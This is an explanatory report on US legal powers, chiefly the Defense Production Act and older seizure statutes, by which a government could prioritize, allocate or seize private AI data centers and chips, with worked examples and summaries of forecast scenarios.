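# Government powers to requisition private data centers and AI chips in a national emergency

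## What would a government be taking, and why might it want to?

When a government requisitions private property, it takes the property or the use of it for a public need, whether or not the owner agrees, and usually pays the owner. Wartime governments have requisitioned ships, factories and railways. Researchers and officials now ask whether a government could do the same with compute, the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. Private companies own most of it, and some 60 very large data centers hold about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

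The American law most often cited in this discussion is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president prioritize and allocate industrial output for national defense. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over terms of service. The dispute concerned the use of Anthropic's models, and the government took no machines. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at an AI company, builds a longer scenario of escalation from that dispute. As of December 2026 there is no public report of any government requisitioning a commercial AI cluster, so anyone writing about the possibility has to reason from statutes, older industries and imagined cases.

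### The parts of a cluster

A cluster is a large group of AI chips wired together in one data center to work on one job. The chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts often count compute in multiples of a common chip, the H100 made by the US firm Nvidia. They also use chip-hours, or the megawatts of electricity a site can draw. Training a leading AI model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip does part of the calculation and has to keep exchanging results with the others, so the network between them is nearly as important as the chips. The same number of chips scattered over a hundred small sites could still answer users' questions, but they would be poorly suited to one large training run.

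The building mainly supplies electricity and removes heat. It needs substations, sometimes its own gas turbines, and pumps that run coolant past the chips. Software assigns jobs to chips, routes work around failed parts and saves progress at intervals. Administrators control that software through access credentials, such as passwords and cryptographic keys, and people without them can't use the machines even if they have physical access. The operator also relies on its staff, because much of what engineers know about a particular system is not written down. When a few senior people leave, jhallard argues, their successors have to learn brittle systems from scratch.

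A government could take all the chips in a data center and still have no leading model to run on them. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a separate file that usually belongs to the company that rents the machines.

### Who holds which part: the example of Abilene

One company seldom owns all these parts. The campus at Abilene, Texas, is the first large site of Stargate, the data center program built around OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Lancium, a developer, provides the land and power infrastructure; Crusoe, a second developer, secured the 900 acres through a ground lease, according to Bisnow. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings, with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by the asset manager Blue Owl as joint sponsors. Banks supplied much of the money. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis,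 in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), put the joint venture for this 206-megawatt phase at $3.4 billion and the construction loan, which JPMorgan Chase arranged, at $2.3 billion. A consortium led by JPMorgan Chase provided another $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

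None of these firms uses the chips. Oracle, the software and cloud company, has a 15-year lease on the site and pays for the Nvidia chips, which it then rents to OpenAI, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The plans for Abilene include eight buildings, 1.2 gigawatts and up to 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*. The arrangement is similar at another Stargate site, under construction in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

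A data center's operator runs its machines, and its tenant rents them. At Abilene, OpenAI is the tenant of the chips, Crusoe operates the buildings, and Oracle operates the computers inside them. A government would therefore have to choose which company to order. An order to Crusoe could keep the power and cooling on, but it would not give officials an account on the machines. Oracle could turn chips over to a new user, but it would have to break its commitments to OpenAI. Only OpenAI could supply its models. The lenders don't run anything, but a government that took ownership would be taking the property whose rent is supposed to repay them. These are inferences from company and press descriptions of the contracts, and nobody has tested them.

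### Forms of control

Governments can get the use of a cluster in several ways, most of which let the owner keep it. The table lists them from mildest to strongest, except that the power to forbid use comes last because it gives nobody any compute.

| Form of control | What the government does | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order (also rated order) | Places an order that the supplier must accept and fill before its other orders | The operator, which serves other customers with what remains |
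| Allocation | Decides how a scarce good, service or facility is divided among users | The operator, within the shares that the government has set |
| Direction of the firm | Tells the management which work to do, or under which security rules | The operator's own managers and staff, under instruction |
| Possession | Takes physical and managerial control without ownership | The government, most likely through the existing staff or a contractor |
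| Ownership | Buys the property, or acquires it by condemnation, the legal process for taking ownership or use against payment | Whomever the government appoints |
| Prohibition or shutdown | Forbids a use, or has the machines switched off | The operator for permitted work; nobody if the site is dark |

Whether a government took possession or ownership of a data center, the same technicians would probably keep running it under a new chain of command, because few officials would know how to run a given cluster. Under possession, however, the owner keeps title to the property and can expect to get it back. Prohibiting computing requires much less cooperation from the people on site. The government can have the electricity cut as a last resort, whereas running the cluster for its own purposes requires credentials, working software and willing engineers.

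Two writers have ranked such measures from mildest to most severe. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places outright seizure last. It predicts that Washington will first require reports on models and large clusters, then set conditions on training and release, then claim priority access to chips and power, and then allocate computing capacity itself. A takeover would follow only if those steps failed or a crisis struck, because it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

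jhallard's essay describes a government making escalating demands on an AI company, more for its models than its machines. The government first demands a model it already uses on new terms, then the newest model, then one retrained to drop its refusals. With each success, engineers slow down, senior researchers resign, and investors reprice the company, until the state controls a firm that has fallen behind. The essay is a thought experiment that sets legal limits aside, assuming a determined government can change the rules. Its argument is more persuasive for a research company than for a data center, because chips run at the same speed whoever rents them, though they also need people who can keep them running.

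### Why a government might want the machines

Much of the debate goes back to two forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024; the relevant chapter is *IV. The Project*. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, in April 2025. Three motives recur in these forecasts and the writing around them: military and cyber defense, pooling compute in one national project, and stopping a dangerous training run.

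The defense argument starts from what AI models can already do. In a letter on strategic compute, OpenAI describes a sharp jump between model generations in the ability both to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it. The company concludes that the United States needs the strongest defensive models and secure compute to run them on. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such models, but a defender who wants thousands of copies of a model searching for weaknesses does need chips for every copy. The Cairo Review essay names military dependence as one of four developments that could push Washington toward firmer control. It argues that once AI models are central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, the state will insist on assured access and a right to override the supplier. This kind of work is easy to split among sites, so a government could probably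 meet the need with a priority order for part of several clusters and leave the rest to their tenants.

Advocates of pooling have a larger ambition. They want to combine the country's compute and researchers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, before a rival does. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the case on security grounds, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. It also cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Such a project would need all the capacity of the biggest clusters, rather than a share of it, for years. The government would probably have to allocate capacity on a national scale,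 take possession of the clusters, or reach an agreement with the owners that made compulsion unnecessary.

People disagree about whether a government would have time for such a project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that the state is bound to step in, but one commenter in the discussion around the post describes a slower path on which it might. If AI could do many jobs before it could do AI research, the economic shock would come first, and governments might use the interval to acquire a monopoly on large-scale compute. If AI research is automated early, a large state project could come too late, though the same exchange leaves open whether a government would still manage to seize control of the finished system.

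Of the possible motives, stopping a training run requires taking the least property. A government might want to do this if it feared that a company may be about to produce a system it cannot control. In June 2026 Anthropic itself asked that the world have an option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, recommends preparing the US government to intervene in automated AI research, but only against work that risks serious and irreversible harm. It leaves open whether the benefits of slowing down exceed the costs, and it warns against any apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. A ban is enough to stop a run as long as the operator obeys. The government would have reason to take possession of the data center if the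 operator refused, or if inspectors could find no other way to confirm that the run had ended.

Pooling computing power and stopping AI development are conflicting aims, though some writers combine them. Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies will find it hard to give up part of their lead to work on safety, whereas a single national effort could decide to wait. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise recommends that a government-run project remain able to abandon rapid development if the evidence goes against it. The weakness in this reasoning is that the rivalry used to justify pooling would still exist when the project had to decide whether to slow down.

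### Two imagined requisitions

Aschenbrenner's forecast involves little seizure in the legal sense. He expected Washington to ignore AGI at first and then act suddenly, as it did with Covid in March 2020, and to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project would "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the usual type of AI chip). *Situational Awareness* suggests a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and the government, modeled on the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He considers literal nationalization possible but unnecessary.

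*AI 2027* offers a more specific scenario, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and presented as a prediction, not a recommendation. In it, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has a defense contract with a DX rating, the top US priority rating. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a note that the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted.

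In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the DPA in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The notes to *AI 2027* explain that this works because the executives have agreed to it beforehand. They bring no lawsuits and accept token payments, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governing structure. The DPA gives this bargain its legal form, and *AI 2027* assumes, without arguing the point, that the act allows it. American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute in the story, but only 50% can be pooled, because the rest sits in small clusters, runs critical services, or would be too hard to secure.

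China starts gathering its compute earlier in the scenario, in mid-2026, by political decision. One group of companies soon uses almost half of the country's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant. But part of China's supply is unavailable at first because it is running internet services or is spread over many small clusters. Chips of different makes are also hard to connect efficiently, and the training code for them is slower and fails more often.

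Neither forecast has reached its main dates. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the 2024 essay against events up to May 21, 2026 and found that most of its predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Its political predictions had done worse. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the DPA for any such project. The government has since become more involved with AI companies in other ways. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary early government access to new models, and Transformer noted reports that officials were discussing public equity stakes in AI firms, which would not give the government use of the firms' chips.

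The *AI 2027* team has changed its emphasis too. In July 2025 it added a year and a half to its median forecast for when AI would outperform the best human programmers. A year later its organization, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, require companies to be more open and spread power over more firms and countries, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario had given one company half the world's compute.

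## Can the Defense Production Act give the US government first call on compute?

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a cloud company to fill its order for computing time before other customers' orders, and the company has few grounds for refusing. Title I also contains a broader power to divide scarce goods and services among users, but presidents have seldom used it, and there is no public record of its use on AI chips. The Act does not currently let the government take the machines themselves. In *AI 2027*, a president uses the Act to close five companies' most ambitious projects and sell most of their compute to a sixth, which goes further than the Act's text supports.

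### The two powers in Title I

Section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511, *Priority in contracts and orders*) lets the president require companies to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. He may also require anyone he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract. A cloud company therefore can't avoid these contracts by declining to bid for government business.

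The power does not cover employment contracts. The government can order a company to supply a service, but it can't use this section to order an engineer to keep working there. This is a gap for clusters, because if the people who knew how to run one resigned, the company would still owe the service but might be unable to provide it.

The same section authorizes the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and to whatever extent he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2023), this power covered only materials and facilities until Congress added services in 1991.

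### Whether rented compute counts

The Act does not define computing power, so the answer depends on general terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. An AI chip is plainly a "material", which covers components, products and items of supply. Rented compute fits best under "services", which include any effort needed for, or incidental to, the use of an industrial resource, as well as effort for "other national defense programs and activities". A data center is a "facility", which covers all types of buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes. The term also covers services relating to the use of a building.

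A company could resist by arguing that "effort" means human work, whereas its tenants pay mostly for machine time. This argument looks weak, because the operator's staff keep the machines running and the definition of "facilities" would probably cover the service even if the definition of "services" did not. No court is known to have decided the question.

The government could find it harder to defend the order's purpose. The Act's definition of "national defense" covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, aid to foreign militaries and directly related activities. It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems. A model that searches power-grid software for weaknesses would fit easily. A national project to build superintelligence would have to be tied to a military or security program,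 though the wording leaves much of that judgment to the president.

### When the president must find scarcity

Subsection (b) of section 101 is the main limit on these powers, though writers often describe it too broadly. It applies only when the government uses them "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the normal civilian market so badly that it causes appreciable hardship.

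An order to one cloud company for part of its capacity needs no such finding, because it doesn't control general distribution. A rule telling every chip seller or cloud company in the country whom to serve would probably need one. According to the U.S. Code notes, the distinction dates to 1953, when Congress kept the powers for defense production but generally ended their use over the civilian market, except during severe shortages.

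Subsection (b) mentions only a "material", so its application to compute is open to dispute. Government lawyers could argue that rented compute is a service and that even rationing it nationwide requires no finding. Opponents could reply that the definition of materials includes services ancillary to the use of a product, which fairly describes renting time on a chip. A cautious president would make the findings anyway. President Trump did so for health and medical resources in March 2020, in an executive order that also allowed control of "applicable services".

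The statute does not support reading the findings as a condition for every use of Title I, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them that way. If they were, the Pentagon would need a presidential finding of scarcity for its ordinary priority orders.

### How priority orders work

The Commerce Department implements the statute through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700), which its Bureau of Industry and Security runs. Every priority order, called a rated order, has a rating of either DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally, regardless of which program they support.

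A valid order has four elements: the rating, a specific delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. The rating includes a code for the program, as in "DX-A2", where A2 stands for missiles and space. The order must support a program on the government's approved list, so officials can't rate a purchase just because they consider it urgent.

Suppliers must normally accept rated orders. The rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2025), requires them to fill these orders "regardless of any other rated or unrated orders that have been accepted". However, a supplier must reject a delivery date that it can't meet, or one that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted at the same or a higher level. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet. A conflict with unrated orders is not a valid reason for rejection.

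The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) also gives suppliers some grounds on which they may refuse:

- The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for something that the supplier doesn't sell or do.
- The supplier makes the item or provides the service only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
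- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Filling the order would violate another Commerce Department rule or order under the same laws.

The own-use exception could matter a great deal for AI. A cloud company rents out chips every day, so it could not rely on the exception. But a company that built a cluster only to train its own models and had never rented any of it out would have a good case for refusing a priority order. The government would then need the allocation power, a voluntary contract or a different law. At a site such as Abilene, where Oracle sells computing service and OpenAI uses it, the exception would make Oracle the natural recipient of the order.

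The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets the ordinary deadlines for replying to an order. Orders for emergency preparedness can carry much shorter deadlines if the buyer states the time limit in the order.

| Order | Comes before | Time to accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Unrated | Nothing | Whatever the parties agree |
| DO | Unrated orders | 15 working days |
| DX | DO and unrated orders | 10 working days |
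| Emergency order, hazard imminent | Depends on its rating | As the order specifies, but at least 12 hours |
| Emergency order, hazard has occurred | Depends on its rating | As the order specifies, but at least 6 hours |

The supplier must answer by these deadlines, but delivery may come later. If an accepted order will be late, the supplier must immediately tell the customer why.

A willful violation can bring criminal penalties of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), which the chipmaker SkyWater Technology wrote for its suppliers. The fine is tiny for a cloud company with 100,000 AI chips, which owns billions of dollars' worth of equipment, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. SkyWater's example is an order to stop all other work until the supplier has completed the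 rated orders, which would cost a cloud company far more than $10,000.

Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company therefore has little reason to delay while its lawyers test the government's authority. The same section forbids companies to charge more for rated orders, or to impose different terms on them, than they would for comparable orders.

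### Which department would handle cloud services

Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy supplies, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, and Defense for water. Commerce is responsible for everything else, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) confirms. Cloud computing would fall to Commerce because no other department's category describes it. The government would also have to involve the Energy Department if it wanted to guarantee a data center's electricity.

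Commerce authorizes other departments, chiefly Defense, to place rated orders for their own programs, so it would not necessarily be the buyer. A department must first determine that the program promotes national defense: Defense for military programs, Energy for energy programs, and Homeland Security for most others. Typically, Defense would approve the program and place the order, and Commerce would step in only if the supplier objected or two orders conflicted.

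Commerce calls this help "special priorities assistance". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) sets out how agencies and companies can ask for it. The rule also added definitions of "materials", "services" and "facilities" to match the Act, which removes one possible argument that the regulation covers only manufactured goods.

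### A rated order for 20,000 chips

Suppose the Pentagon needs 20,000 AI chips for 60 days to search military software for security flaws. It turns to a cloud company that has 100,000 suitable chips but has already leased 90% of them to other customers. This hypothetical applies rules that officials wrote with factories in mind.

The Pentagon confirms that the work belongs to an approved program and sends the company a DO-rated order with a starting date. The order is for 20,000 chips for 1,440 hours each, or 28.8 million chip-hours. The Pentagon pays what a comparable customer would pay, and it must have the money to cover the bill. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would be about $86 million.

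The company has 15 working days, or about three weeks, to accept or reject the order. A DX rating would reduce this to two weeks, and a valid emergency order could reduce it to hours. The company already rents out chips, so it can't claim that it doesn't supply the service. It also can't refuse on the grounds that its tenants have signed long leases. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an internal order for that department's own purchases, likewise says that a rating binds the supplier even when existing unrated customers suffer.

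The company should use its 10,000 idle chips first, because the scheduling rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires a supplier to rearrange its other work only if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. If the company can also buy or rent more chips in time, it can pass the government's rating on to its own suppliers, which then have to favor its order over their other customers' orders.

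If no extra chips are available, the company must take 10,000 from its tenants, about 11% of what they lease. The regulation ranks rated orders above unrated ones but doesn't rank the unrated ones, so the company largely chooses which tenants lose chips. It would probably start with customers on cheap interruptible plans, whose contracts already allow it to reclaim the chips. If a tenant's own lease has a DO rating, a second DO order for the same period can't displace that tenant, but a DX order can.

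The Pentagon's technical requirements affect this choice. Searching software for flaws divides easily into separate jobs, so the company could use chips in several buildings. If the order called for 20,000 chips wired together for one training run, the company might have to clear a whole hall and move some of its customers to the idle chips elsewhere. The total shortage would still be 10,000 chips, but more customers would have to move. If preparing the hall took longer than the order allowed, the company would have to reject the date and offer a later one.

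The company's staff keep running the machines, and the Pentagon gets an account on 20,000 of them, much as any other customer would. It doesn't get control of the other 80,000, or access to the tenants' models and data. After 60 days the order ends, and the chips go back to ordinary business unless the Pentagon places another order.

The displaced tenants would have little recourse against the cloud company. Section 707 should defeat a claim for damages over the missing chips, including any fixed penalty in the contract for lost service. The protection covers only losses that result from complying with the order. If the company used an order for 10,000 chips as an excuse to take 15,000 from its tenants, it would probably be liable for the extra 5,000. Section 707 also doesn't oblige tenants to keep paying for chips they can't use, so most would expect a refund or a longer lease.

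An AI company in the middle of a training run could save its progress and resume on the same chips two months later, or try to rent others in a tight market. If it then broke commitments to its own customers, it might also claim protection under section 707, which covers failures that result "indirectly" from compliance. The wording doesn't make clear whether a company can rely on somebody else's compliance. A tenant working on an approved defense program could ask Commerce for help. Whether the government would owe tenants anything is a separate constitutional question.

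The priority power is therefore strongest when the government wants an ordinary commercial service, needs only part of a company's capacity, and can pay for it. Officials could place similar orders with several companies, or renew them every 60 days. But each order needs a supplier, a program and a budget, and a long series of orders would eventually look like control of the whole market.

### How far the allocation power goes

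Allocation works on a whole supply instead of one customer's place in the queue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the present procedures, for use in emergencies and at other times. Commerce can issue three types of order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. Every large cloud company might have to keep 10% of its chips available for defense work.
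- A directive tells a company to do something or refrain from doing it. Commerce might forbid cloud companies to sign new leases of more than 50,000 chips.
- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity that someone may devote to a particular use. Commerce might cap the chip-hours available for training new models.

The compute examples are inferences from the Bureau of Industry and Security's general descriptions. They suggest allocation could serve aims that a priority order can't. An allotment could in theory slow AI training across the country without giving the government any chips, although officials would have to explain how the limit promoted national defense as the Act defines it.

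The agency holds that it may allocate any material, service or facility in its charge, and the statute's text supports this broad reading. James Baker, a former military appeals judge and legal adviser to the National Security Council, has expressed doubts about relying on an allocation power that governments have used so little. The lack of practice is a serious problem because companies have more reason to challenge an unfamiliar order in court, and officials have no recent example to follow. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that it had issued no allocation order in over a decade. It also had no approved form for collecting the information that such an order would require.

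That changed within months. *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (Trump, 2026) made both scarcity findings for recoverable critical minerals on July 30, 2026. A week later Commerce published a directive on black mass (shredded battery scrap) and on tungsten waste and scrap. Sellers must allocate all their monthly sales to US buyers unless Commerce grants an exception, according to *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (CM Trade Law, 2026). The directive took effect on August 27 and lasts for a year.

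The scrap order suggests how quickly the government could act. Commerce skipped the usual public consultation, citing urgent and compelling circumstances, and invited comments afterward. Companies can request relief on grounds such as exceptional hardship or irreparable harm, and Commerce aims to answer within 14 days. According to CM Trade Law, they must still comply while a request is pending. An AI order could move at a similar pace if the rules were ready, and could start with an equally simple requirement, such as that companies lease certain chips only to American customers.

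The order is weaker evidence of how far the Act reaches, because it keeps goods in the country but lets their owners choose among American buyers. It doesn't require anyone to sell to a named company, give up working equipment or stop serving existing domestic customers. Baker's concern still applies to those stronger measures.

Commerce's rules are also an obstacle to the transfer that *AI 2027* describes. Under the policy in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department should use allocation only when priority orders can't meet defense needs, or when they would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It should spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Taking nearly all of five companies' compute to benefit a sixth seems to do the opposite. The government could amend the regulation, but it would then have to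 defend the new policy under a statute that refers to allocating facilities, not transferring them to a competitor.

### What the Act no longer contains

Title II of the original Act authorized the president to requisition equipment, materials and the facilities needed to make or operate them, with just compensation to the owners. Congress let that title lapse in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, along with three other disused titles. Titles I, III and VII remain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* describes Title III as a set of financial incentives, including loans, purchases and the power to install government equipment in private industrial plants.

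The history weakens the argument that Title I includes a power to seize property. Congress gave the president separate powers to set priorities, to allocate and to requisition, and later kept only the first two. An order that left a data center's owner in place but gave the government all its capacity indefinitely would test the boundary between allocating and requisitioning. The government has to use other laws to take possession or ownership.

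Title I also does not clearly let the government change the terms on which a company sells a product. That issue arose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits for its Claude models. It is less serious for an order for raw computing time, because cloud companies already sell it to customers who run their own software, though cloud contracts also restrict some uses.

### Using Title VII to find the compute

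Officials need to know who has the chips before they can place sensible orders. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena or other means when he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. President Biden used the Act this way in October 2023, in Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. The order didn't take compute from anyone, but it was the most direct use of the Act on AI up to that time.

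The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups of companies. Those developing the most powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results. Those that owned or acquired very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at a single data center with fast internal connections. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a precision common in AI training, so the cluster threshold equaled about 100,000 H100s.

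Critics argued that Congress meant section 705 for studies of the defense industry and for enforcing the Act, not for permanent supervision of a new technology. The question was never decided. Commerce proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but didn't finish the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

Section 705 itself was unaffected, so a later president could demand similar reports. A list of clusters would show officials which companies could fill a large order, but it would be less useful without current figures on leases and idle capacity. Officials could place a rated order without this information, because a supplier that can't deliver has to explain why, but they would be guessing if they tried to allocate compute across the whole industry.

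### Expiry and the bill in Congress

Most of the Act is temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it. The main powers lapsed after September 30, 2025, and Congress later restored them until September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, contains the next extension. It replaces that date with December 11, 2026, the same day that temporary funding for the federal government expires.

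On December 3, congressional leaders were still negotiating a package of year-end bills to pass before the deadline (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). As of December 5, there is no public sign that Congress has extended the Defense Production Act beyond December 11.

A second lapse would remove the general authority for new rated orders and allocations under Title I, but some related powers would survive. Section 707, the liability shield, has no expiry date. A 1975 law preserves the president's separate Title I authority over materials and equipment needed to maximize domestic energy supplies, as it stood that year, before Congress extended it to services. Commerce could still set priorities under the Military Selective Service Act, but the president has delegated that authority to it only for "materials and facilities", according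 to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The delegation doesn't mention services, so the legal basis for prioritizing rented compute would be weaker than it is under the Defense Production Act.

A pending House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), would provide a longer-term renewal, extending the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

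The bill would narrow Title I. It deletes the words "or appropriate", so the president could use the main powers only when "necessary" to promote national defense. To control the general civilian distribution of a material, the president would need a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, in addition to the two scarcity findings. That control could last up to a year and be extended once, by up to 180 days. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for violations from $10,000 to $100,000.

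There is some disagreement about how much this would change. The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as covering every use of the Title I priority powers. But in the bill's text the requirement is in subsection (b), next to the scarcity findings, so it applies only to control of the civilian market. On that reading, the Pentagon could still place its order for 20,000 chips without a declared emergency if the order was necessary for national defense, while a nationwide system for rationing chips would need one.

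One clause of the bill, however, would let agencies waive or revise their own rules to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If the bill's definition of that term covered AI chips or computing services, the government could shorten the reply deadlines or drop some of the grounds for refusal, including the one that now protects companies that use their clusters only for their own work.

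## Which US laws allow the government to seize a data center itself?

No federal statute names data centers as property the government may seize. The closest are three laws that let the president take possession of private plants for military production. Congress wrote the original versions between 1916 and 1948 for munitions works, shipyards and mines, so whether they cover a data center would depend on whether computing counts as making something. The government can also condemn land and buildings in peacetime, but that procedure probably doesn't extend to the servers inside. The president would need a law like these to seize a data center, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills on his own.

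### Three laws written for factories

The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section, 10 U.S.C. 4882, is the modern version of a 1916 law. During a war, or when war is "imminent", the president can order products or materials from any company that makes them or could make them. The company must fill that order before any others. If it refuses, or won't sell at a price the government considers reasonable, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and have the government run it.

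The *Utilization of industry* section, 50 U.S.C. 3816, works in much the same way but doesn't require a war. It is part of the Military Selective Service Act, a 1948 conscription law. The president must determine that prompt delivery of the goods is in the interest of national security. Congress must also have authorized the government to buy them "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the atomic energy program. An order for the Pentagon's own cyber defense could meet that test, but one on behalf of a joint project with private AI companies probably couldn't.

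A 1917 law, 50 U.S.C. 82, allows the broadest seizures, but only "in time of war". It lets the president take over "any factory", or part of one, whether or not the government has a contract with the owner.

| | 10 U.S.C. 4882 | 50 U.S.C. 3816 | 50 U.S.C. 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | War, or when war is "imminent" | When the president finds that national security calls for prompt delivery | "Time of war" |
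| What the government can order | Necessary products or materials | Articles or materials for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Ships and war material |
| What it can take | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily convert to making them | Any plant, mine or other facility of the company | Any factory, or part of one |
| Must the company refuse an order first? | Yes | Yes, or fail to fill it | Not under the broadest paragraph |
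| Payment | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental | Just compensation, set by the president; an owner who disputes the sum gets half and can sue for more |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to three years in prison and a fine | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both | None in this section |

Executive Order 12742, which President George H. W. Bush signed in 1991, delegates the power to place orders under all three laws. The Commerce Department places orders for most industrial goods. The delegation excludes the power to take property, so only the president can decide to seize a plant. The ordering stage could move quickly, because a department that the defense secretary asks to place an order has 10 days to do so or to refer its objections to the White House.

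Whether the government can use section 82 could depend on the meaning of "war". Congress has not formally declared war since 1942, and a 1947 act ended the Second World War for the purposes of this section. Government lawyers could argue that any major conflict is a time of war. Their opponents could reply that Congress uses broader phrases, such as "armed hostilities", when it wants to cover undeclared conflicts. Section 4882 is easier to invoke, because a president could conclude that war was imminent before any fighting began, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such decisions.

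### Does a data center manufacture anything?

Section 4882 applies to plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The government's best argument is that a cluster manufactures something, because a training run turns data and electricity into a model's weights, and the military might urgently need that model. The section also covers a plant that a department head thinks could readily convert to military production, so the official who wants the plant partly decides whether it qualifies.

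A cloud company could reply that it manufactures nothing. Its tenants train the models, and the company only rents them machine time, which is a service. The legislative history supports this argument, because Congress added services to the Defense Production Act in 1991, but the industrial mobilization law it reenacted in 1993 still covered only "products or materials". The government could argue that this sequence means little, because the 1993 act replaced two similar provisions and Congress may not have thought about computing.

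In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant physical things and did not include digital files sent over the internet. The ruling doesn't control what "articles" means in a military statute, but it would make it harder to argue that a model's weights are articles.

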